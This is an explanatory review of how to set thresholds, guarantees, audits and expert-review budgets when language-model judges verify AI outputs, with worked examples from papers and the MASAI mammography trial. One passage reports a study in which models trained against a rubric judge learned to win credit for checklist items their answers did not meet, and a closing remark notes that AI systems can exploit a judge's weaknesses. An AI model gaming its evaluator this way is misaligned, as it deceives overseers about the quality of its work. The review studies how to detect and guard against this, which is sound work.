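*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, January 2026) tested cost-based escalation in content moderation. Language models decided whether texts and short videos broke a content policy, and a small second model estimated the chance that each decision was right. The estimate used the probability the language model gave each possible answer, the confidence the language model stated, and whether it chose one of two special answers, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". An answer of "inconclusive definition" suggests a gap in the policy, which its writers should fix. The researchers chose the threshold that minimized cost on a separate set of examples.

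The method escalated 148 of about 900 decisions that GPT-4o mini made about texts, while the best standard confidence measure escalated 331. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38. Results varied more on videos. The cost fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o mini, but the method did not improve on the best standard measure for three of the nine models.

The dollar figures are too favourable, however. The printed cost formula adds the cost of every error that gets through and subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, so it counts each catch twice. Releasing everything without review cost $127 for 150 errors, or about 85 cents per error. A review cost about 64% of that, or 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would have cost about $80, more than twice the reported total.

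Counting each catch once gives roughly $120 for the new method and over $200 for the best standard measure. The new method is still much better at choosing what to escalate, but with these costs it barely beats having no reviews, because the study's thresholds were too high, usually around 50%. Under Chow's rule, if a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, even a perfect reviewer should see only decisions with less than a 36% chance of being right.

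### Guarantees and selective prediction

Often nobody can put a number on the harm a released error would do. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's approach, which needs that number, with one where the user instead limits the error rate among accepted answers and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit.

This is a form of selective prediction, which means answering only when confident enough. Lowering the threshold can only raise coverage. It usually raises the error rate too, but Lonkar notes that this depends on how well confidence tracks errors.

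Releasing a set of verdicts can meet a limit on the average error rate even when some of them would cost less to send to an expert. Suppose 900 verdicts each have a 99% chance of being right and another 100 each have a 60% chance. Releasing all 1,000 gives about 49 errors, which meets a 5% limit, but the 100 doubtful verdicts account for about 40 of those errors. With the costs in the first example and an expert who errs 5% of the time, releasing the doubtful verdicts costs 40,000 and reviewing them costs 10,000. A user who knows the costs should therefore use them to set the threshold and treat the guarantee on the average error rate as an additional limit.

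### How *Trust or Escalate* sets a threshold

The share of errors in a sample can be low by luck, so a guarantee has to allow for chance. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for judges that choose the better of two texts. It works as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set, a sample of questions with people's answers. The main experiments used 500.
2. Run the judge on all of them and record each verdict and its confidence.
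3. Start with a high threshold. Count the verdicts it accepts and how many of these disagree with the people.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If n is the number of accepted verdicts and k the number of disagreements, the bound is the highest rate at which k or fewer disagreements in n would still have a 10% chance of occurring. The binomial distribution gives this exactly.
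5. If the bound is within the target, lower the threshold and repeat. When it exceeds the target, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The invented counts below show the procedure for a target of 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Within target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 160 | 8 | 5.0% | 8.0% | Yes |
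| 0.85 | 230 | 16 | 7.0% | 9.6% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% | No |

The method would choose 0.85, although the observed disagreement rate at 0.80 was also under 10%. It guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets will lead to a threshold whose true disagreement rate is within the target. It tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, because trying many and keeping the best-looking one would favour thresholds that did well by chance. The starting threshold must accept at least 22 questions, since with fewer, even no disagreements can't bring the bound below 10%.

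To calibrate several judges, Jung and colleagues start with the cheapest on the whole set, remove the questions it accepts, calibrate the next judge on the rest, and so on. With three judges, each gets a third of the permitted 10% chance of failure, so the chance that any of them exceeds the target error rate is at most 10%. The cascade's error rate is an average of the judges' error rates, so it can't be higher than the worst judge's. The guarantee covers only questions that a judge accepts, and those that reach a person have that person's error rate.

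### Simulated Annotators and the 2024 results

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inflated, as long as higher confidence generally means fewer errors, but poor scores lead to low coverage. Jung and colleagues found that judges' ordinary scores were far too high and replaced them with a method called Simulated Annotators. The judge sees five examples of one person's choices and predicts what that person would choose now. It does this for five people, averages the probabilities for each answer, and uses the highest average as its confidence, which is low when the simulated people disagree.

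For GPT-4 Turbo, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 percentage points to 10 on chatbot answers, and from 20 to 4 on summaries. Much of the gain did not depend on imitating anyone, since the gaps rose only to 11 and 8 points when the researchers gave the examples random choices.

The cascade consisted of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

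| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Coverage | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Runs that met it when GPT-4's threshold came from the observed rate | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Accepted verdicts that came from GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% |

The third and fourth rows show the benefit of the upper bound. Choosing the lowest threshold with an acceptable observed rate failed about half the time. On the chatbot answers, GPT-4 without a threshold agreed with people only about 78% of the time, so it never met the target.

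The cascade's cost depended on the target and the number of simulated people per judge. With a target of 80% and one simulated person per judge, the cascade cost 22% as much as asking GPT-4 about everything once. With a target of 85% and five simulated people, it cost 2.8 times as much. At the 85% target, using five simulated people instead of one raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%.

These judges are now obsolete, but the method does not depend on the model. A follow-up, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), trains a separate confidence estimator for the same cascade and reports meeting the target more consistently on all four datasets tested.

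### Choosing among several candidates

A user with ten candidate proofs may want a judge to pick the best one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that the 2024 method breaks down here, because the judge must divide its probability among many candidates and high confidence no longer reliably means few errors. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the higher one had the lower rate of agreement with people. For one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty. A random order would give about 50%.

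Their solution has two stages. The first uses the calibration set to find how long a shortlist must be to contain people's favourite answer at least 90% of the time. If the judge's top three include it that often, the shortlist is the top three. In the second stage, the judge picks one answer from the shortlist if it leads the others by a large enough margin, and otherwise abstains. A second calibration sets this margin so that the pick is right at least 90% of the time when the shortlist contains the favourite. Together, the stages guarantee agreement of at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

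With ten candidates, the one-stage method met this target in only 48% to 79% of runs, while the two-stage method met it in over 90% for all judges and datasets in the main comparison. For the largest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the two-stage method also raised coverage to 64% to 72%, compared with 50% to 58% for the one-stage method. Cascades of two or three judges covered 74% to 81% of questions on the summaries and met the target in over 90% of runs.

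The combined guarantee also assumes that raising the required margin does not make the shortlist more likely to miss the favourite. Li, Zhou and colleagues checked this assumption on their data but did not prove it.

### How many checked cases a guarantee needs

If the accepted calibration cases contain no errors, the sample size is easy to calculate. With a true error rate η, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − η)ⁿ. For 90% confidence that the rate is below η, this chance must be at most 10%, so

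n ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − η).

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | about 3,890 |

Supporting a 1% error rate takes at least 230 labelled cases that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts half the questions, that means labelling at least 460. This is manageable for short factual claims. For research papers that each take an expert two days, it would take 920 days of work, so a 1% guarantee is out of reach for most users, and a 0.1% guarantee for practically all of them.

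Each tier needs more cases when the allowed failure probability is split among tiers. In a cascade of three judges with a 5% error limit, each judge needs 67 accepted cases without an error instead of 45, and later judges can draw theirs only from the questions that earlier judges declined.

The cases must also be independent. Lonkar warns against counting pages of one bank statement, or invoices made from one supplier's template, as separate trials. Steps of one proof aren't independent either, because one misunderstood definition can spoil many of them. If 230 steps come from ten proofs, and errors in the same proof have a modest correlation of 0.1, the steps carry about as much information as 72 independent ones. A clean record on 72 steps rules out an error rate of about 3%, but not 1%.

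### Agreement and truth

Jung and colleagues' guarantee concerns agreement with people, which can differ from truth, as one of their examples shows. When asked who Nikola Tesla was, one chatbot replied only that he was a great electrical engineer, while another gave a longer biography that called him "she". Mistral-7B preferred the longer answer, and so did every person who compared them, so the method counted the model's verdict as correct.

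Using human labels as the standard is reasonable if the question is which answer people like. For a claim of fact, errors in the labels weaken the guarantee. If a judge disagrees with the labels on 5% of accepted questions and the labels are wrong on 7%, the judge's true error rate could be from 2% to 12%, depending on how often the judge and the people make the same mistakes.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates its thresholds against known answers instead. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its confidence is below one threshold, it searches the web and tries again. If its new confidence is below a second threshold, it abstains. The average error rate stayed within the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set.

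With an error limit of 20%, search raised one judge's coverage of a set of search-engine questions from 7% to 82%. But with a limit of 5%, no combination covered more than 21% of the questions, and many covered almost none. These judges were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones would presumably do better. Strict guarantees are useful only if the judge is already very accurate on a large share of questions.

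Two details weaken the result. A small language model decided whether each answer matched the known one, so the labels may contain errors. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs and keeps the one with the most coverage. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this search.

### Questions that change after calibration

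All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration set, though small differences between the two may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, it still met its target in over 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and got mostly different lists of pages, but the error rates stayed within their limits.

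Larger changes can undo the guarantee completely. When Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations, its error rate rose from 7% to between 34% and 83%. A rule based on the classifier's confidence escalated only 8% to 36% of days, because many of the wrong predictions had high confidence. A separate check for unfamiliar weather and flow data flagged every day at every station, so the system sent everything to review, which was safe but saved no work.

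A change in the base rate can have the same effect. A threshold calibrated on the invented judge's first pile of papers would be useless on the attempts at open problems, where far fewer proofs were sound. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent evidence that guarantees on language models' outputs fail when the data changes, unless someone re-verifies them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can't in general carry over from one AI agent to another, because they can depend on what each agent does.

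Training a model against a judge pushes the model's answers toward the judge's weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed models that earned rewards when a judge credited their answers with meeting items on a checklist. Among items the judge had newly begun to credit, the share that the answers did not meet rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Training larger models produced the same pattern on the medical questions.

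A calibration set collected before such training would greatly overstate the judge's reliability afterwards. The remedy is to collect new labels on the current model's outputs after every round of training, and preferably to keep the judge used for release decisions out of the training.

### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A judge can meet an overall limit on errors while doing very badly on one kind of question. Suppose it accepts 900 claims about algebra, of which 3% are wrong, and 100 claims of novelty, of which 23% are wrong. That makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, which just meets a 5% limit.

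*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports on an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported assertions in chatbots' answers. The scorer matched the reference ratings on 92.4% of 288 answers, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on how the prompt pressured the chatbot. Anyone using the scorer to compare those prompts could mistake its errors for differences in the chatbots' behaviour. The reference ratings came from another language model, so these figures measure how often the scorer disagreed with that model.

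The direct solution is to calibrate each group separately, which takes many more labels. With ten kinds of question and a 5% limit on each, 45 clean cases per group would give 90% confidence in each group taken alone. Being 90% confident in all ten at once takes 90 clean cases per group, or 900 altogether. Small groups may never have that many, and sending all their questions to an expert is then safer.

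### Random audits of accepted claims

To catch confident mistakes, a system can also send randomly chosen accepted claims to an expert. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that shows why such audits are necessary. If a judge is wrong on a share π of all questions, and the system escalates a share b of the questions and a share r of the judge's errors, the error rate among the rest is

π(1 − r) / (1 − b).

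The hypothetical judge was wrong on 11% of its 1,000 papers. Escalating the 200 least certain verdicts caught 70 of its 110 errors, so the error rate among the other 800 was 0.11 × 0.36 / 0.8, or about 5%. But r, the share of errors that escalation catches, can't be calculated from the escalated papers alone, because an expert who finds 70 errors there can't tell whether the judge made 80 in total or 300.

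The audit must choose claims at random with known probabilities. If it covers 10% of novelty claims and 1% of algebra claims, each audited novelty claim represents 10 claims and each audited algebra claim represents 100. Checking only suspicious cases gives a misleading estimate of accuracy. In *Validating the Comparison*, under one kind of prompt, 67% of the scorer's positive findings were right on a set of hard cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends a minimum audit rate within each group, such as each language or task type, because an adequate overall rate can leave some groups almost unchecked.

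Audits also show when a judge has become less accurate. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) finds that any audit rate above zero can work eventually, and a higher rate mainly speeds up detection. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 claims a week and its error rate jumps from 1% to 5%. Auditing 20 claims gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error that week, and auditing 100 gives a 99% chance. Finding an error among 20 claims is weak evidence of a change, though, because it would happen in 18% of weeks even at the old rate. At 20 audits a week, it takes nearly 12 weeks to collect the 230 clean cases that support a 1% error rate.

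Checking the results every week makes a false alarm more likely over time. If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 weeks is 88%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* therefore recommends a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once, with a stated probability, however often someone checks the results. These bounds are wider than ordinary ones at any single check.

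*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used simulated judges to test a method of this kind, which combines many machine verdicts with a few human audits. The bounds remained valid when the judges were biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82, and when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. The method also needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

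Automation bias can affect audits too, so the auditor should not see the machine's verdict. A second expert can recheck a random sample of the first expert's decisions to estimate h for the cost formula. Yu and colleagues also recommend estimating reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions.

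## Dividing limited expert time

A cost-based threshold identifies the questions worth sending to an expert, but the experts may not have time for all of them. If the threshold escalates 400 proofs a month and the available specialists can read only 200, somebody has to decide which 200 they read.

### When capacity sets the threshold

If experts have H hours a month and each review takes t hours, they can do H/t reviews a month. The natural approach is to score the questions by how much each needs a review, then work down from the highest score until the hours run out. The threshold is then the score of the last question reviewed, so it depends on how many other questions arrived that month and on the costs of errors and reviews. In the cost formula, a review now costs more than the expert's fee because it displaces another review.

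Out of 1,000 papers a month, the invented judge from the first section gave 200 low-confidence verdicts, of which 70 were wrong. If experts who never err review all 200, only the judge's 40 confident errors remain. If volume doubles to 2,000 papers, the judge gives 400 low-confidence verdicts, but the experts still have time to review only 200.

| What the user does with 2,000 papers | Errors left among released verdicts |
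|---|---|
| Keeps the threshold and lets papers wait | 80 in 1,600 (5.0%), but 200 more papers join the backlog every month |
| Reviews 200 doubtful verdicts at random | 150 in 1,800 (8.3%) |
| Reviews doubtful rejections first | 129 in 1,800 (7.2%) |

Reviewing rejections first works better than choosing at random because 45% of the judge's doubtful rejections were wrong, compared with 22% of its doubtful acceptances. Even so, when the number of papers doubles, the number of remaining errors more than triples. This order suits only a user who minds wrong rejections and wrong acceptances equally, because no expert sees the doubtful acceptances, which include 40 flawed proofs.

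Waiting times can grow sharply even when reviewers have enough capacity to keep up. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average number of questions waiting or under review is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If the volume of questions doubles and raises u from 45% to 90%, that average rises from 0.8 to 9.

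### How STOC 2027 rationed its reviewers

STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its 99-member programme committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had already risen by 50% and 66%. In November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers. That is about 17 per committee member, whereas 800 papers would have been about 8 each. Outside reviewers share the work, but authors expect decisions three months after the deadline.

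The committee responded mainly by making papers harder to submit. STOC's call for papers limits each author to five submissions and requires named authors, a public copy of the paper and a 20- to 30-minute video. Because the papers are public, reviewers can also use language models without breaching confidentiality.

Watching every video once would take between 555 and 830 hours. However, STOC's *Author Video Instructions* make watching optional, and they allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This rule saves reading time but leads to some false rejections. That tradeoff is easier to justify for a conference, which needs speakers who can explain their work, than for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

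In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the rules' five-paper limit might hurt students whose adviser is very active, and worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. Nobody knows how many submissions the rules deterred. The total exceeded the committee's forecast, but it might have been much higher without the rules. FOCS, another leading conference in the field, may change its process too, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions through *FOCS community survey* until 4 January 2027.

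### Reviews per valid solution

Better filtering of solutions before they reach experts can also save the experts' time. Nie and colleagues argue that, for open research problems, a filter should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing no more than a set share of the valid ones. Valid solutions are rare, and discarding one may lose a discovery, whereas letting an invalid one through only takes up some of an expert's time.

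If p is the share of candidates that are valid, r the share of valid ones lost and s the share of invalid ones rejected, the first section's formula for reviews per valid solution found becomes

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / [p(1 − r)].

Suppose 2% of 1,000 candidates are valid, close to the share in the Erdős screening study, where 13 of 700 responses solved the intended problem. If the filter rejects 5% of the valid candidates, the expert's workload is as follows.

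| Invalid solutions rejected | Invalid ones left to read | Valid ones left to read | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 980 | 20 | 50 |
| 60% | 392 | 19 | 22 |
| 90% | 98 | 19 | 6 |

An expert with time for 117 reviews would find all 19 valid solutions that remain after the stronger filter, but only about five of those that remain after the weaker one.

### OSVerify

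Nie and colleagues' filter, OSVerify, relies on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. It divides the work between a model that proposes errors and a model that checks them:

1. A model splits the solution in two and may split each part again. Together with the whole text, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, the proposer lists specific errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It sees the whole solution every time, so it can tell whether a step has its justification elsewhere.
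3. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any single error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote in which the same model judged the whole solution 16 times. They chose a fairly weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

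| | Putnam100 (competition) | Hard2Verify (competition) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid / invalid solutions | 50 / 58 | 37 / 163 | 35 / 59 |
| Vote | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Untrained OSVerify would leave experts with 52%, 50% and 34% fewer invalid solutions to read than the vote would. More votes did not close the gap. On Putnam100, the vote's rejection rate stayed at about 40% when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64.

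The research problems are the most relevant to expert review, but less expert time is saved on them. If 2% of candidates were valid, then at the rates in the last column experts would review 34 candidates per valid solution with the vote, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the trained validator. Only the results on Putnam100 come close to the 90% rejection rate that would reduce this number to 6.

Putnam100 is also the least convincing of the three tests. Its valid solutions come from the competition's official archive and its invalid ones from AI models, so the verifier may partly be responding to style. In addition, the trained validator was trained on other Putnam problems. FirstProof-Eval mostly avoids the style problem because AI systems wrote 77 of its 94 solutions. But only 35 of its solutions are valid, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows just one, and a single proof can change the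 threshold a lot.

Nie and colleagues chose each threshold for the main results using the same solutions they tested it on, which makes every method look better. They also ran a fairer test on Putnam100, setting the threshold with 100 separate valid solutions. With a target of losing at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting could not reject any solutions without risking a loss above that limit. OSVerify's advantage over voting therefore seems real, at least on competition problems.

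The expert labels also contained errors. Expert annotators had marked every step correct in 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions. Nie and colleagues re-examined these solutions and found five invalid, including one that relied on a theorem that does not exist.

### Errors in eleven OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with frontier models in place of the weak ones, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The papers' main conclusions still hold after revision.

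Whether a filter should have rejected these papers depends on what counts as valid. If a paper is valid when its main theorem can be proved by roughly the method it describes, all 11 should pass, and the validator should label the mistakes as minor. If every step has to be right as written, all 11 should fail. A user has to choose between these definitions before limiting how many valid solutions the filter may reject. Finding the mistakes is useful under either definition, because a reader can check a specific objection much faster than a whole paper. To work out how much expert time the method saved, we would also need to know how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

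As part of a problem-solving system, OSVerify also passed proofs of three open statements related to the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other areas, and experts later confirmed the proofs. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These examples don't show how often the method succeeds, because its failure rate on such work is unknown.

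### Why the riskiest claim may not come first

When there is time for only a few reviews, it seems natural to start with the claims most likely to be wrong. But a review is useful only if it changes what happens next. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

risk × correctability × impact / cost,

where correctability is how clearly the available evidence points to a specific correction.

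The best rule for escalating a single question compares the expert's accuracy with the machine's. When expert hours are short, the gain from review should also be divided by the time the review takes. Suppose claim A has a 60% chance of being wrong, but the data from its experiment are missing, so an expert who spends eight hours on it has only a 10% chance of detecting an error if there is one. Claim B has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an expert who reads the cited article for an hour has a 90% chance of detecting an error if there is one. Ranking by risk would put A first, but reviewing A finds an average of 0.6 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.0075 errors per hour, while reviewing B finds 0.3 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.27, or 36 times as many.

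Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers contained a planted error, and reviewers could check only 144 answers. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both filled the list almost entirely with wrong answers. But the evidence allowed a definite correction for only about 43 of the wrong answers on the risk-based list, compared with 102 on the list ranked by review value.

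The difference came from the types of error. An altered number is easy to correct using its source table. A claim that overstates the scope of a finding may be obviously suspicious, but the evidence often doesn't determine the correct scope. In one run, the value ranking selected 56 of the 60 altered numbers and none of the 60 overstated claims.

This result depends heavily on how the test was built. Park and colleagues assigned a correctability and an impact to each type of error, and a program rather than a person decided which errors could be corrected. The value ranking also left more serious errors unreviewed than the risk ranking did. Most importantly for verification, the test gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer. Finding a fatal gap in a proof is valuable even if nobody can repair it. For a verification question, "correctability" should therefore mean the chance that the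 expert can reach a reliable verdict, as in the example of claims A and B.

A model can sometimes make corrections itself and leave experts only the doubtful cases. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas and found that about 42% of the formulas checked in each were wrong. A language model then judged the formulas and proposed replacements, and people reviewed the ones it flagged as doubtful. The FOLIO sample reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about 20% of it, whereas reviewing in no particular order would take over 76%.

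Better selection can't explain all of this saving. If people reviewed 20% of the formulas and all of them were wrong, accuracy would rise only from 57.5% to 77.5%. The remaining 12.5 points must come from the model's own corrections. The method works when the model is good at the task and rarely flags a correct formula as doubtful. In the FOLIO sample, one model did so only about 3% of the time.

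### One full review or several small checks

An expert with a fixed number of hours can read a whole argument once or make several narrower checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when the small checks are better. Their example is a claim that two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, multiply to give a third, C. A person can verify it by doing the whole multiplication, which is exact but long enough to invite slips. The alternative is a shortcut called Freivalds' check:

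1. Choose a column x of random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by x and compare the two answers.

If C is wrong, the answers differ at least half the time. Five correct checks therefore let a wrong C through at most once in 32 tries.

Zhang and colleagues allow for human slips. With 120 units of effort, they assume that a person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time. Split among five checks, the same effort gives 24 units each, and the person does each check correctly about 99.15% of the time. The AI also has to supply what each check needs, which they assume it does 99% of the time. The limits on the two errors for the five checks are

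false acceptance: (1 − 0.9915/2)⁵ = 3.3%

false rejection: 1 − (0.99 × 0.9915)⁵ = 8.9%.

| Method | False acceptance, at most (target 5%) | False rejection, at most (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 8.9% |

Five is the only number of small checks that meets both targets. With four, a wrong C could pass up to 6.25% of the time even if the person made no mistakes, and with six, a correct C would fail too often.

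No people took part, so all the human error rates here are assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would also meet both targets.

The more serious limitation for AI outputs is that few claims have a test like Freivalds'. Each run of that test has at least a 50% chance of detecting a wrong entry in C, but an expert checking individual steps of a proof can detect a wrong step only by checking that step. If one step of a 100-step proof is wrong, checking five at random finds it 5% of the time. To cut the chance of missing it to 5%, the expert would have to check 95 steps, which is nearly a full review and would still miss errors that lie between steps.

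Experts can improve on random choice by checking where a model, such as OSVerify's proposer, flags a possible error. But they then lose the guarantee that random choice provides, because the model may never flag the real mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed share of checks at random and letting experts use the model's flags to choose the rest. The guarantee then depends only on the random checks.

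### Fatigue, practice and changing skill

An expert's accuracy can change during the day, so their hours are not interchangeable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A similar decline among referees would lead them to reject many more sound proofs. People can also get better with practice, as the raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did.

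Fatigue can affect even easy work. In a dataset of everyday images labeled by many people, nine annotators passed the attention checks but were over 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions than in the first.

The paper's remedy is a router that considers the time and the expert's recent record, and sends more questions to the machine when the expert is likely to be tired. In simulations based on three of these annotators, it raised the whole system's accuracy by 1 to 3.5 percentage points compared with a router that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although for one of the three the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

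Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Performance fell by at most 0.4 points when all feedback on the expert's recent answers was withheld. A team that cannot build such a router could therefore get part of the benefit by giving the hardest questions to rested reviewers and limiting session length. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern. But a system that has stopped sending questions to a tired expert gets no feedback showing whether that person has recovered, so it still needs to send an occasional question.

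Learning each expert's strengths also takes expert time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train routers by asking at most one expert about each example instead of all of them. These routers were as accurate as those trained in the standard way, and training them took less than 40% as many expert queries. The method still needs examples with known answers.

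### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence on dividing expert time by a machine's score comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening supported by AI. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

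According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If every examination had either one or two readings, that means about one in eight had a second.

The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026. The study counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next round or within two years of the last round.

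| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result narrowly meets the aim, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

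The trial shows that the arrangement worked as a whole, but not how much of the effect came from the reading rule and how much from the detection support. A single reader with the AI's help may have been better than two readers without it. In this setting, the extra help evidently outweighed any harm from automation bias.

*Performance across different versions* retrospectively compared two versions of a scoring model and found that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, the ones readers were most likely to miss. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these would have had a single reader, a weakness that matters for any cascade. The comparison also shows that an update can change which cases cross a fixed cut-off, so the cut-off needs checking whenever the software changes.

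CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and their partners described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, lets the AI decide some cases alone. It uses past cases to find the ranges of AI scores where clinicians are more reliable than the AI, and sends cases in those ranges to clinicians. On historical British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. These results were calculated from stored records, so they are weaker evidence than a trial in which radiologists worked under the new rule.

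### From mammograms to AI outputs

MASAI's basic design could work for AI-written papers. One expert would read every paper, and a second would read those that a model judge rates most suspicious. This saves less time than leaving the low-risk papers unread, but it gives people a chance to catch the judge's confident errors. If there are too many papers for an expert to read each one, reading a random sample of the low-risk papers is the closest substitute.

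Safety evidence like the trial's is harder to get for research papers. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms or appears at a later screening, so researchers could count the misses in both groups, but an error in a paper may stay hidden for decades, especially if few people use the result. Screening programmes can also set a cut-off using many thousands of past images with known outcomes. Research papers vary far more than these images do, so a threshold set on proofs in algebra may work poorly for proofs in geometry.

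Finally, tumours don't change in response to the scoring program, whereas AI systems can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. When they do, a rule that gives less human attention to papers rated low-risk directs experts away from the errors the judge is worst at detecting.

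## How errors combine across tiers

Reviewing doubtful claims does not catch the wrong claims that an earlier verifier has accepted. In an invented example, a formal checker has settled everything it can, and 1,000 claims remain, 200 of them wrong. A model judge accepts 600 right claims and 40 wrong ones. It escalates the other 360, of which 160 are wrong, to an expert who accepts every right claim but misses some of the wrong ones.

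| Expert | Errors the judge accepted | Errors the expert missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 85% of the wrong claims | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Catches 65%, after seeing the judge's tentative verdicts | 40 | 56 | 96 |
| Catches all of them | 40 | 0 | 40 |

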